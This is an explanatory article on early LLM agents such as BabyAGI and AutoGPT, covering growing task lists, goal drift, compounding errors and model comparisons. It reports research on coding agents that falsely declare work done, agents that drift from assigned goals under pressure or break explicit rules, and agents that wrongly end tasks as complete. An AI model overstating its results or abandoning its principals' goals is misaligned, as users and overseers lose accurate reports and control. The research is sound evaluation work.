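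An outside check has to test what the agent claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false statements in agents' reports on programming work, and 69.3% of them overstated how far the task had succeeded. One agent changed some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking, so the user's version had not changed. Another reported that all changes were in place after the program had built without errors, but part of the page still had the old text boxes. Both agents had outside feedback, from tests or a build, but neither check covered what the user had asked for.

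## Growing task lists and drifting goals

BabyAGI had no test for whether a run had met the user's objective, and the model tended to add tasks faster than the loop could finish them. A run could therefore spend hours on relevant tasks without delivering what the user wanted.

### Five new tasks for each one finished

Each BabyAGI cycle removes one task from the list. If the model then adds *k* new ones, the length of the list changes by *k* − 1, so the list shrinks only when *k* is zero.

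In LangChain's weather run, the list began with one task, "Make a todo list". It held 5 tasks after the first cycle and 9 after the second, because each cycle removed one task and added five (*k* = 5). At that rate, the list would have 1 + 4*n* tasks after *n* cycles.

| Cycles | Tasks finished | Tasks waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 41 |
| 20 | 20 | 81 |

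Only the first two rows come from the run itself. The others illustrate what would happen if the same rate continued. In a real run of 20 cycles, the model might add fewer tasks once the list covered most of the subject, or lose some while reordering them.

The task list empties only if the model adds fewer than one task per cycle on average. The model adds every task in a run except the first, so in a run that ends after *N* tasks, it has added *N* − 1 tasks in *N* cycles. In the weather run, the model added five tasks in the first cycle. To finish after those five, it would have had to add nothing in the next five cycles.

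The prompts made that unlikely, because the task-creation prompt required new tasks after every result. The port also turns every non-empty line of the reply into a task, so if the model had answered "No new tasks are needed", the scaffold would have added that sentence to the list as a task.

The prioritisation prompt included "Do not remove any tasks", so the model was not allowed to drop tasks that had become pointless. None of the three prompts in the cycle instructed the model to check whether the objective had been met. Without a cycle limit, the port's loop would have kept running even with an empty task list, although it would have made no more paid calls.

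The model also made mistakes. Under the prompt, new tasks were not supposed to overlap with open ones, but the model added a task to determine the probability of precipitation when "Collect data on the expected precipitation for the day" was already on the list. It also added research into historical weather patterns, which a report on today's weather has little need for. A more capable model might have written fewer and better tasks, but it would have had to disregard its instructions to write none.

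### How the report moved to the back

A growing list doesn't have to stop an agent from finishing. If BabyAGI's scaffold had added new tasks at the end and not reordered the list, the five tasks from the first cycle would have run in cycles 2 to 6. The last of them was to publish the weather report, so the agent would have reached it in cycle 6, however many tasks came after it.

The prioritisation call changed this order. Creating the weather report was third on the list after the first cycle. After the second, it was eighth out of nine, just ahead of publication, because the model had moved all five new tasks and a check of current conditions ahead of it.

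Each cycle completes one task, so if the model also puts *j* new tasks ahead of a given task, that task's position changes by *j* − 1. It makes sense to leave the final product until last because it depends on the preparation. But if the model adds at least one preparatory task in every cycle, the run never reaches the final product.

A later version of Nakajima's script made this ordering explicit. *BabyAGI源码解读(2)*, a Chinese-language commentary on the code, reprints a prioritisation prompt that ranks prerequisites and essential tasks highest but still tells the model not to remove any tasks. The same version partly fixed the problem by changing the task creation prompt to let the model answer that there are no tasks to add. The code ignores that sentence when parsing the reply, and the program stops once the list is empty.

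With these changes the list could shrink, but only if the model stopped proposing new tasks, because there was still no separate check for whether the objective had been met. The later script also limited the prioritisation reply to 2,000 tokens and replaced the task list with that reply, so if the list grew too long, the tasks at the end would disappear without warning. At roughly 20 tokens per task, this would happen at about 100 tasks, and the lost tasks could well include producing the final product.

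### Five Windows tutorials

In his article for Tom's Hardware, Piltch also described asking BabyAGI to identify and write five how-to articles about Windows 11. It listed the articles and completed the first one. Then it changed the entire list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It kept finding more Windows topics until Piltch stopped it with Ctrl+C.

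Piltch found the tutorials slightly more detailed and accurate than AutoGPT's, though still thin. The model could therefore write individual tutorials of modest quality. The run failed because no part of the system assembled five of them into a set and then ended the process.

Piltch wrote that BabyAGI seemed to have no memory of what it had promised or done moments earlier. He doesn't say which version he used, but the code of LangChain's port suggests a more specific fault. No single model call had both a record of the finished work and control of the task list. The call that executed tasks received the names of finished tasks, but it couldn't skip a repeated topic or end the run. The two calls that controlled the list received at most the latest finished task, and the instruction to avoid overlap covered only open tasks.

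A tutorial from two steps earlier was therefore missing from both prompts that shaped the list, so the model could propose the same topic again without breaking any instruction. Although the objective included the number five, the model also could not tell in either call how many of the five tutorials already existed.

The vanished list suggests a model error as well. If the model dropped the second tutorial while reordering the tasks, it failed to follow the instruction not to remove any. A scaffold that kept its own copy of the list could have put the tutorial back. It could also have given the names of all finished tasks to the two calls that controlled the list, making repeats easier to avoid.

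A test of completion would not have helped with some objectives, such as BabyAGI's default, "Solve World Hunger". When Piltch ran BabyAGI with this objective, the agent wrote a list of six tasks, including working with governments and establishing food banks, and changed the list after every turn. Nothing that a program on his computer could write would complete those tasks, so even with a perfect test, the agent would have kept running until the user's credit ran out.

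### Three meanings of goal drift

Reports of runs like Piltch's often describe the agent as losing its goal. Researchers now call this goal drift, but they use the term for more than one problem, and each needs a different remedy.

One is *task growth*, in which tasks multiply while the objective stays the same. This happened in both BabyAGI sessions. Every task in the weather run concerned the weather in San Francisco, and Piltch's agent wrote about Windows 11 throughout.

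Another is *displacement*, in which a subtask replaces the objective it was meant to serve. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift this way. Its examples are an agent that keeps searching for information after it has found what it needs, and a checker that rejects correct results because it gives more weight to its role than to the overall task. GPT-4 also rejected correct graph colourings, but that behaviour alone doesn't show whether it was following its role too strictly or misreading the graph.

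The most serious kind of drift is a *change of goal*, in which the model pursues an objective that conflicts with the one it was given. For example, an agent told to cut a fund's carbon emissions might start choosing investments for their profits.

In their 2023 discussion of Auto-GPT's performance, AutoGPT's maintainers wrote that the agent must not alter or expand the task without involving the user. But an agent sometimes has to revise its plan to reach the original objective. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no agreed criterion for separating acceptable adaptation from drift. For example, an agent that set new priorities based on fresh intelligence would be adapting, while one that acted on a misreading of the commander's intent would be drifting.

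In 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI both restated the objective in every prompt, except those for AutoGPT's helper agents. This rules out the simplest explanation for goal drift, that the objective fell out of the context window during a run.

The prompts often lacked a usable record of progress towards the objective, such as the results of earlier BabyAGI tasks. Without one, a model may be unable to determine how much work remains, even if the prompt states exactly what the user wants.

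However, restating an objective doesn't ensure that the model acts on it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which the intention is missing from later prompts, from "binding drift". In binding drift, the prompt contains both the goal and the things it concerns, but the model loses the connection between them. Repeating the objective prevents only commitment drift. Researchers have to measure what a model does to find out whether it still follows a goal in its prompt.

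### Measuring drift with a stock portfolio

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated stock market. The model played a portfolio manager at a fictional firm, with tools to buy and sell shares. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each share served only one of these goals, so the model's trades showed which goal it was following.

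The researchers first ran each agent without pressure, as a baseline. They then ran it for 30 trading quarters in which it received news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These messages gave reasons to pursue the other goal but contained no direct instruction to adopt it. Once the agent had traded against its own goal, it also received news praising the change.

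The main drift score compares how much of its available money the agent invested in line with its goal:

drift = share in the baseline run − share in the test run

If the agent invested 80% in line with its goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. Negative scores count as zero. The researchers ran each condition with 20 random seeds, which varied the messages, and averaged the scores.

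In tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all drifted under pressure when the system prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and to ignore the other completely, removed most of the drift.

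The stronger prompt worked less well when the agent had to change course. In this second test, the agent first pursued profit as a step towards lower emissions, then had to recognise when to return to its main goal. The researchers measured its trades over the next ten quarters and whether it sold the shares it had bought for profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed minimal drift after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. It never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few that it had bought while seeking profit.

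This second test resembles displacement, since an intermediate aim keeps guiding the agent after it has served its purpose. The agents were worse at selling old shares than at buying new ones, so an agent could invest this quarter's money correctly while most of its portfolio was still in shares bought for the abandoned aim.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply in almost every case, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. Next, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless examples.

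Arike and colleagues suggest that the models increasingly copied the pattern of behaviour in their context, even when it no longer suited the goal. Language models repeat phrases in much the same way. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

AutoGPT's prompt had a similar layout, with the goals first and the agent's earlier replies after them, so the same mechanism could have affected it. But its history was far shorter, and ordinary users did not send it messages that opposed its goal. BabyAGI's execution prompts contained task names and no earlier replies, so the model had little behaviour to copy. The accounts of 2023 runs describe unnecessary and unfinished work but no clear case of either agent adopting a goal opposed to the user's.

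### Drift in newer models

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues used the same stock market to test models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4o mini for comparison. Every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift under 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers used a strengthened version of the stronger prompt, so part of the improvement may come from the wording.

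The newer models were less reliable when they took over a run from another model. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and had it continue for ten quarters. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning and the open model Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version in which the goal changed, several models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the old ones.

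Confusion may have caused some of this drift. GPT-5 mini had trouble following its goal perfectly when the system prompt did not state explicitly that the budget included shares the agent already held, but did so consistently once that was added. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to order patients, most models recovered from a bad record much more easily. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler choices helped.

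*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic job. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each received 12 programming requests in a row, under a standing rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

In one condition, GPT-5 mini had a rule to favour speed over repeated security checks. It followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke it in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it showed no comparable drift. The other two models rarely broke either rule in this pair of conditions. Across three pairs of values, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke their rules mainly when the comments appealed to security or privacy.

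Some of this may not count as drift. One comment, from a supposed security reviewer, warned programmers not to put passwords in the code, and a careful human programmer might also question the original rule after reading it. But the agents had explicit instructions, and GPT-5 mini's growing number of violations looks more like a change of goal than anything in the BabyAGI sessions does.

### BabyCatAGI's fixed list

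Task growth had a much simpler remedy than these forms of drift, and Nakajima applied it within weeks. According to Taskade, a maker of productivity software, he released a version called BabyBeeAGI in late April 2023 that could stop after completing its task. He followed it with BabyCatAGI, a script of about 300 lines. According to E2B's directory of agents, the main difference from the original is that the task creation call runs only once, at the start. The scaffold then works through the resulting list.

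After that first call, *k* is zero in every cycle, so a list of five tasks is empty after five executions. At the rate of the weather run, the original BabyAGI would have had 21 tasks waiting by then. The new program still relied on OpenAI's models, but its list stopped growing because no later call could add to it.

A second directory, AI Agent Store, likewise describes a plan that BabyCatAGI creates once. The program also recorded which tasks depended on which, and passed the relevant results to later tasks. It had a search tool that read web pages and extracted information, and it combined the results in a summary report at the end. Because Nakajima made so many changes at once, a better report from BabyCatAGI would not show which change had helped. However, it follows directly from the code that the task list no longer grew.

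Even with a fixed list, finishing every task doesn't mean the work is good. BabyCatAGI stops when it has gone through its tasks, even if the search returned nothing useful or the model wrote a poor answer. For Piltch's tutorials, it could have planned five articles and stopped after writing them, but one might still have confused the Start menu with another program.

Because BabyCatAGI plans all its tasks at the start, it can't adapt the plan to what it finds. Suppose it plans a weather report with one search for the day's conditions, and the result contains the temperature but not the humidity. The original BabyAGI could add a search for humidity, but BabyCatAGI has to write the report without it unless the search tool happens to find the figure within the same task. A plan made before any research also depends on the model's initial assumptions, and a wrong one can affect every task on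 the list.

A scaffold could combine the two designs by limiting the total number of tasks and letting the model add one only when a result leaves a specific gap. A limit of ten tasks, for example, would allow the humidity search and still guarantee that the run ended. But the model would have to recognise the gap, and GPT-4 often judged its own results poorly.

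## How small errors added up over many steps

Even an agent that never loops or invents results makes ordinary mistakes, and a long task gives it more chances to make one that matters. Early mistakes also persist or cause later ones, so the chance of success falls with each added step. This problem is called *compounding errors*.

In the simplest model, a task has *n* steps and the agent must get all of them right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the agent can't repair a mistake, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the task length, in steps, at which the agent succeeds half the time, ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

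| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would look competent to someone watching a few steps, but it would complete a 50-step task only about once in 13 attempts. This matches METR's notes on its twelve tasks, where many runs failed because of one ordinary error.

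### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that autoregressive language models could not become reliable. These models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun used *e* for the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. He concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, he was still calling them doomed in September 2025.

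The slide gives no measured value for *e*, and the result depends heavily on it. Fifty AutoGPT replies of 300 tokens each come to 15,000 tokens. The whole series would be correct about three times in ten million if one token in 1,000 were fatal, but 86% of the time if one in 100,000 were.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

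A second assumption is that errors are permanent, but a model can sometimes correct them. If it writes that 17 × 3 is 41, then checks the multiplication and corrects it to 51, the final answer is still right. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made this point in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, about models that reason in writing before they answer. The chance of a wrong answer can rise after a mistake and fall after a correction, so it need not grow with every token.

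Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but treats the two assumptions behind it as claims to test against data. If a model that allows recovery from errors fits the data better, LeCun's formula is still mathematically valid but doesn't describe how language models behave.

### How much repair helps

If an agent makes a mistake in a share *e* of its steps and catches and fixes a share *r* of those mistakes, its effective error rate is *e*(1 − *r*). For an agent with a 5% error rate, fixing 80% of mistakes lowers the effective rate to 1% and raises the chance of completing 50 steps from 8% to 61%. Fixing half of them raises it to 28%.

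In AgentBench, GPT-4 solved 78% of the household tasks, at roughly 35 turns each, which requires 99.3% success per turn under the power formula. It solved 32% of the database tasks, at roughly five turns each, which works out at only 80% per turn. The model and the basic loop were the same, but the tasks differed in difficulty and in how much harm a mistake did. GPT-4 could look in the wrong cabinet in the household game and then try another, but one badly formatted reply could end a database run.

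An agent can repair a mistake only if it has information that something went wrong, recognises the problem, and has a different action available that can still fix it. The chance of repair, *r*, is found by multiplying the chances of these three conditions. If each held half the time, *r* would be 12.5%, and a 5% error rate would fall only to about 4.4%. The agent would then have an 11% chance of completing 50 steps, hardly better than with no repair.

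In the basic version of BabyAGI, *r* was close to zero because the run received no outside feedback and the scaffold could not reopen a finished task.

AutoGPT received the results of its commands, but its short history limited how far back it could trace an error. If a wrong choice at step 5 caused a failure at step 20, the model needed step 5 in its prompt to find the cause. Within GPT-4's context limit, the history held about eleven short steps or three longer ones, so it had usually dropped step 5 by then. Some mistakes, such as a sent tweet, also couldn't be undone. In the tests of self-criticism, GPT-4 often failed to notice errors even when the evidence was in its prompt.

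The model was therefore partly responsible for the low *r*, and newer models got stuck on failed actions less often. But a better model helps little if its scaffold doesn't give it feedback, and Kwa and colleagues noticed that the newer agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback or where they had to look for relevant information.

Attempts at repair can also do damage. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends that evaluations count both the errors a system repairs and the correct answers it spoils. If *b* is the chance that the agent spoils a correct step, the effective error rate becomes

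*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*b*.

With *e* at 5%, *r* at 80% and *b* at 1%, the error rate per step is 1.95%, and the chance of completing 50 steps is 37%, down from 61% without false alarms. Even rare false alarms have this much effect because correct steps outnumber mistakes by 19 to one.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula with repair still assumes a constant error rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

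Nearly all the models were almost perfect at the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones started out just as accurate.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as a run went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because the models were influenced by their own earlier mistakes. To test each explanation, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's past answers with artificial ones, chose how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when all the past answers were correct, so length was partly responsible. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*,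 and it resembles the way language models repeat phrases.

Making models larger solved only the problem of length. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether all their earlier answers were wrong or all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training by reward may have made the models more likely to produce a correct result than a likely continuation. The setup also removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so the models may have handled each turn independently.

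Without this training, the same models still made more errors when their history contained errors, even when asked to write out their reasoning. AutoGPT's prompt had a "reasoning" field, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no such training, so the field probably did little to prevent this. The experiment did not include either model.

Self-conditioning makes an imperfect run harder to rescue, but it doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because it begins only after the first mistake. Suppose an agent errs in 5% of its steps, and each mistake left in the prompt adds two percentage points to that rate. Its chance of completing 50 steps without error is still 8%, but the average number of mistakes rises from 2.5 to about 4.2. An agent that repairs mistakes well would have more work to do, but AutoGPT had little ability to repair them, so a run that had gone slightly wrong was likely to get worse.

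Self-conditioning also seems to occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on the household game ALFWorld resembled it. They looked for descriptions of repeated mistakes, so these shares probably include ordinary loops.

Telling the models to recheck their totals did not solve the problem. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

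Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, which makes sense for a running total because the model needs only the latest figure. AutoGPT's scaffold also dropped old steps. This may have removed some mistakes from view, but it also discarded useful results, and the vector store could later bring the mistakes back.

The same paper contains evidence against LeCun's claim that only a major redesign could help. In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six steps when it answered directly. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100, although it also writes one token at a time. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 2,176. Under the power formula, GPT-5's result implies about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps.

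Training and written reasoning sharply reduced the error rate in adding numbers. Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and LeCun also complained about factual accuracy and control, but his formula applies to simple tasks too.

### A half-life for agents

Counting steps works for a running total, but real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used working time instead. METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute a person would need. If *T* is the 50% time horizon and *t* is the length of the task, the agent succeeds with probability

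0.5^(*t*/*T*).

This is the power formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes has a 98.9% chance of getting through each minute. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The same agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

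High reliability is only possible on much shorter tasks. Under Ord's formula, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as *T*, 90% of the time on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks one seventieth as long.

A table that METR published in January 2026 lists GPT-4's time horizon as 3.5 minutes. A one-hour task is about 17 times as long, so the formula gives GPT-4 roughly a seven in a million chance of completing it. For a task this long, the estimate is very sensitive to *T*. A horizon of five minutes would raise the chance to one in 4,096, about 35 times higher.

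Ord used the same test results as METR. METR had fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers to each model's results, and Ord found that his curve, with only one, fitted about equally well overall, though better for some models and worse for others. He compared the curves by eye and called the evidence "merely suggestive". He argued that if the constant risk is real, it would indicate that agents have to get through many subtasks in a row and are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

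People did better on long tasks than they would have under the formula's constant risk of failure. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant risk would mean about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the figures mixed people of different ability.

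### Does the risk stay constant?

The agents' results also depart from Ord's formula, which assumes a constant risk of failure. The formula predicts that 80% time horizons will be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times shorter. Agents therefore failed more often on short tasks than the formula predicts.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which has a second number, *k*, for how the risk changes over time. With *T* still the 50% horizon, success becomes

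0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*).

A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original formula, and a *k* below 1 means the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

With a *k* of 0.6 and the 3.5-minute horizon, GPT-4's chance of completing a one-hour task would be about 2%, some 3,000 times higher than under a constant risk. On a one-minute task it would be 72% instead of 82%. The 2% is only a rough guide, because 0.6 is a typical value for agents and was not measured for GPT-4. On both curves, GPT-4 would usually fail at work that takes a person an hour, but neither gives a reliable estimate of its success rate.

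Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then disputed that METR's curves can reveal a falling risk. The curves combine many tasks, some harder per minute than others. If half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%, the average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. After an hour, an agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones, and the average risk is about 1% per minute. The combined risk falls even though the risk within each task is constant. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

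Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk rises during a task, the two-hour success is less likely. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public records of individual runs.

No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk in Zhao's main analyses. METR's older data suggested a rising risk for the five strongest models. In the newer data, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising risk in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method assumes that runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a longer version of a short one, which METR's data can't confirm. A rising risk might come from compounding errors, or from long tasks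 being harder than their human working time suggests.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports an accelerating risk and advises developers to expect worse results than the power formula gives. However, its projections are hard to reconcile with that formula. It projects 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 61% per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is only about 2%.

Human working time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with task length. GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes falls within that range, so assuming a constant risk of failure per minute is an especially doubtful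 way to judge its chances on longer tasks.

### Small gains and longer tasks

The power formula also implies that, when errors are rare, the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its effective error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. Raising success per step from 99% to 99.5% increases that number from 69 to 138, even though it improves the score on a short test only slightly. Sinha and colleagues point out that scores on short tasks can therefore appear to level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

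The gain is much smaller when errors are common. Raising success per step from 50% to 60% increases the task length an agent can handle from one step to 1.4. A better model that halves *e* has the same effect in the formula as a better scaffold that repairs half of the errors, since both double the length.

Greater accuracy at each step does not help if one step is impossible. An agent with a 99.9% chance of success at each of 49 steps but no tool for the fiftieth never completes the task. BabyAGI could not look up the weather, so better writing would not have made its weather reports true. Its growing task list was a separate problem, because the formula assumes a fixed number of steps. If the list keeps growing and the run never reaches the last task, doing each task more accurately will not finish the job.

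The formula also fails when errors share a cause. After the helper in METR's password test researched the wrong person, every later step that relied on that research was wrong for the same reason. Carrying out those steps more accurately would still have produced an email to the wrong person.

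## The same kind of loop with different models

In the formulas for compounding errors, a better model and a better scaffold can have the same effect, because both lower the error rate per step. One way to separate their effects is to keep the scaffold and replace the model.

### AutoGPT with four models

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested AutoGPT-style agents with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and the openly available Vicuna. Every agent received the task as its goal and wrote its reasoning, a plan and a criticism before each command, as in the original program. The researchers turned each possible action into a tool and added one to three examples of its use, because the agents had done poorly with written instructions alone.

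One test was WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products copied from Amazon. A typical instruction was to buy a folding storage box in faux leather, 60 × 40 × 40 cm, for less than $160. A purchase succeeded only if the product, attributes, options and price were all correct. Yang and colleagues used only the first 50 instructions because GPT-4 was expensive to run. The other test was 134 games of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

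The table includes a baseline for each test, a smaller model that earlier researchers had trained to imitate demonstrations of the task.

| Agent | WebShop: purchases made | WebShop: successes out of 50 | ALFWorld: successes out of 134 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 34 | 12 (24%) | 65 (48.5%) |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 43 | 6 (12%) | 10 (7.5%) |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 48 | 7 (14%) | 11 (8.2%) |
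| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained baseline | 50 | about 11 (22.7%) | 41 (30.6%) |

On WebShop, GPT-4 succeeded twice as often as GPT-3.5, but the gap is only six purchases and could be due to chance. A program that always bought the first search result succeeded 6% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did little better. The gap of 55 games on ALFWorld is too large to be due to chance. AgentBench, which used a different loop, found a similarly large gap on its household tasks.

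Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and Claude did badly on ALFWorld because they had no example of a complete game. Both models struggled when an instruction left steps unstated, such as how to heat a mug before putting it on the countertop. GPT-4 did much better without more examples in the prompt, but they might have helped the other two models, so a better scaffold could have closed part of the gap.

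Vicuna scored zero because it could not write replies in the required format. Its score doesn't show whether it could have chosen the right product, since the scaffold never received a command it could carry out.

Both tests were easier for an agent than AutoGPT's usual work. Each ALFWorld prompt listed the available actions, and the game returned a result after every move. GPT-4's 48.5% score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would have managed a business or a Twitter account.

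### Step limits and trained baselines

The trained baseline on WebShop used one model to write the search query and another to choose products and options. Yang and colleagues describe GPT-4 as superior to this baseline, but GPT-4 led by less than one purchase in 50. Its lead of 24 games on ALFWorld is more convincing.

The language models were also allowed fewer steps than the baselines, 20 compared with 100 on WebShop and 35 compared with 50 on ALFWorld. This may have lowered their scores relative to the baselines, but it doesn't favour GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, since both had the same limits. The tests also ended too early to show how either model would have done at the fiftieth step of a long run.

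The ALFWorld baseline got stuck in loops too. In one game it had to put a pepper shaker in a drawer. It went to the same cabinet about a dozen times in a row, put a salt shaker in a drawer by mistake, and then kept returning to another cabinet. Yang and colleagues found that most of its unfinished games ended with repeated, meaningless actions. An agent can therefore get stuck without AutoGPT's scaffold or a large language model.

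### Games the agents wrongly considered finished

Yang and colleagues also report a completion rate for ALFWorld but never define it. They say that in most incomplete games, the baseline ran out of steps. For the language models, a completed game was therefore probably one in which the agent treated the task as done and ended the game itself.

On that reading, AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 completed 86.6% of its games but succeeded in only 7.5%. It ended about 116 games, 106 of them wrongly. With GPT-4, it ended 78 games, 13 of them wrongly. The same scaffold, which accepted the model's output that a task was complete, ended far more games wrongly with the weaker model.

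The exact numbers are doubtful because some of the printed figures are inconsistent. The paper's precision column should equal the success rate divided by the completion rate. It does for Claude, where 8.2% divided by 79.1% is 10.4%, but for GPT-4 the division gives 83% and the table has 62.8%. Leaving out Vicuna, five of the eight ALFWorld rows don't match.

If GPT-4's precision is correct and its completion rate is incorrect, it ended about 103 games, and about 38 of those endings were wrong. On the same assumption, GPT-3.5 would have had 118 wrong endings. Either way, GPT-3.5 was wrong more than ten times as often as it was right, while GPT-4 was usually right.

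### The same bad advice for both models

In another experiment, each prompt also included an action suggested by the trained baseline and an instruction for the model to use its own judgement. On ALFWorld, many of these suggestions were irrelevant or repetitive. GPT-4's successes rose from 65 to 69, while GPT-3.5's fell from 10 to 4.

In one game, GPT-3.5 had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. Without suggestions, it listed the likely places and decided to try the next shelf. When the suggestion was to go to shelf 2, where it had just been, it agreed, reasoning that it should examine the shelf again "to make sure I didn't miss anything". In another game, GPT-4 had found a bar of soap when the baseline suggested putting down a hand towel. GPT-4 called the suggestion irrelevant and picked up the soap.

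GPT-3.5 was also easily misled on WebShop. When the researchers gave it random suggestions, its success rate fell from 12% to 6% and it made about half as many purchases.

This may help explain AutoGPT's loops. Its scaffold put the model's recent replies back into the prompt, often twice, so a poor command looked like a precedent for the next one. GPT-3.5, the default in AutoGPT's early main loop, was the model more likely to follow such a precedent.

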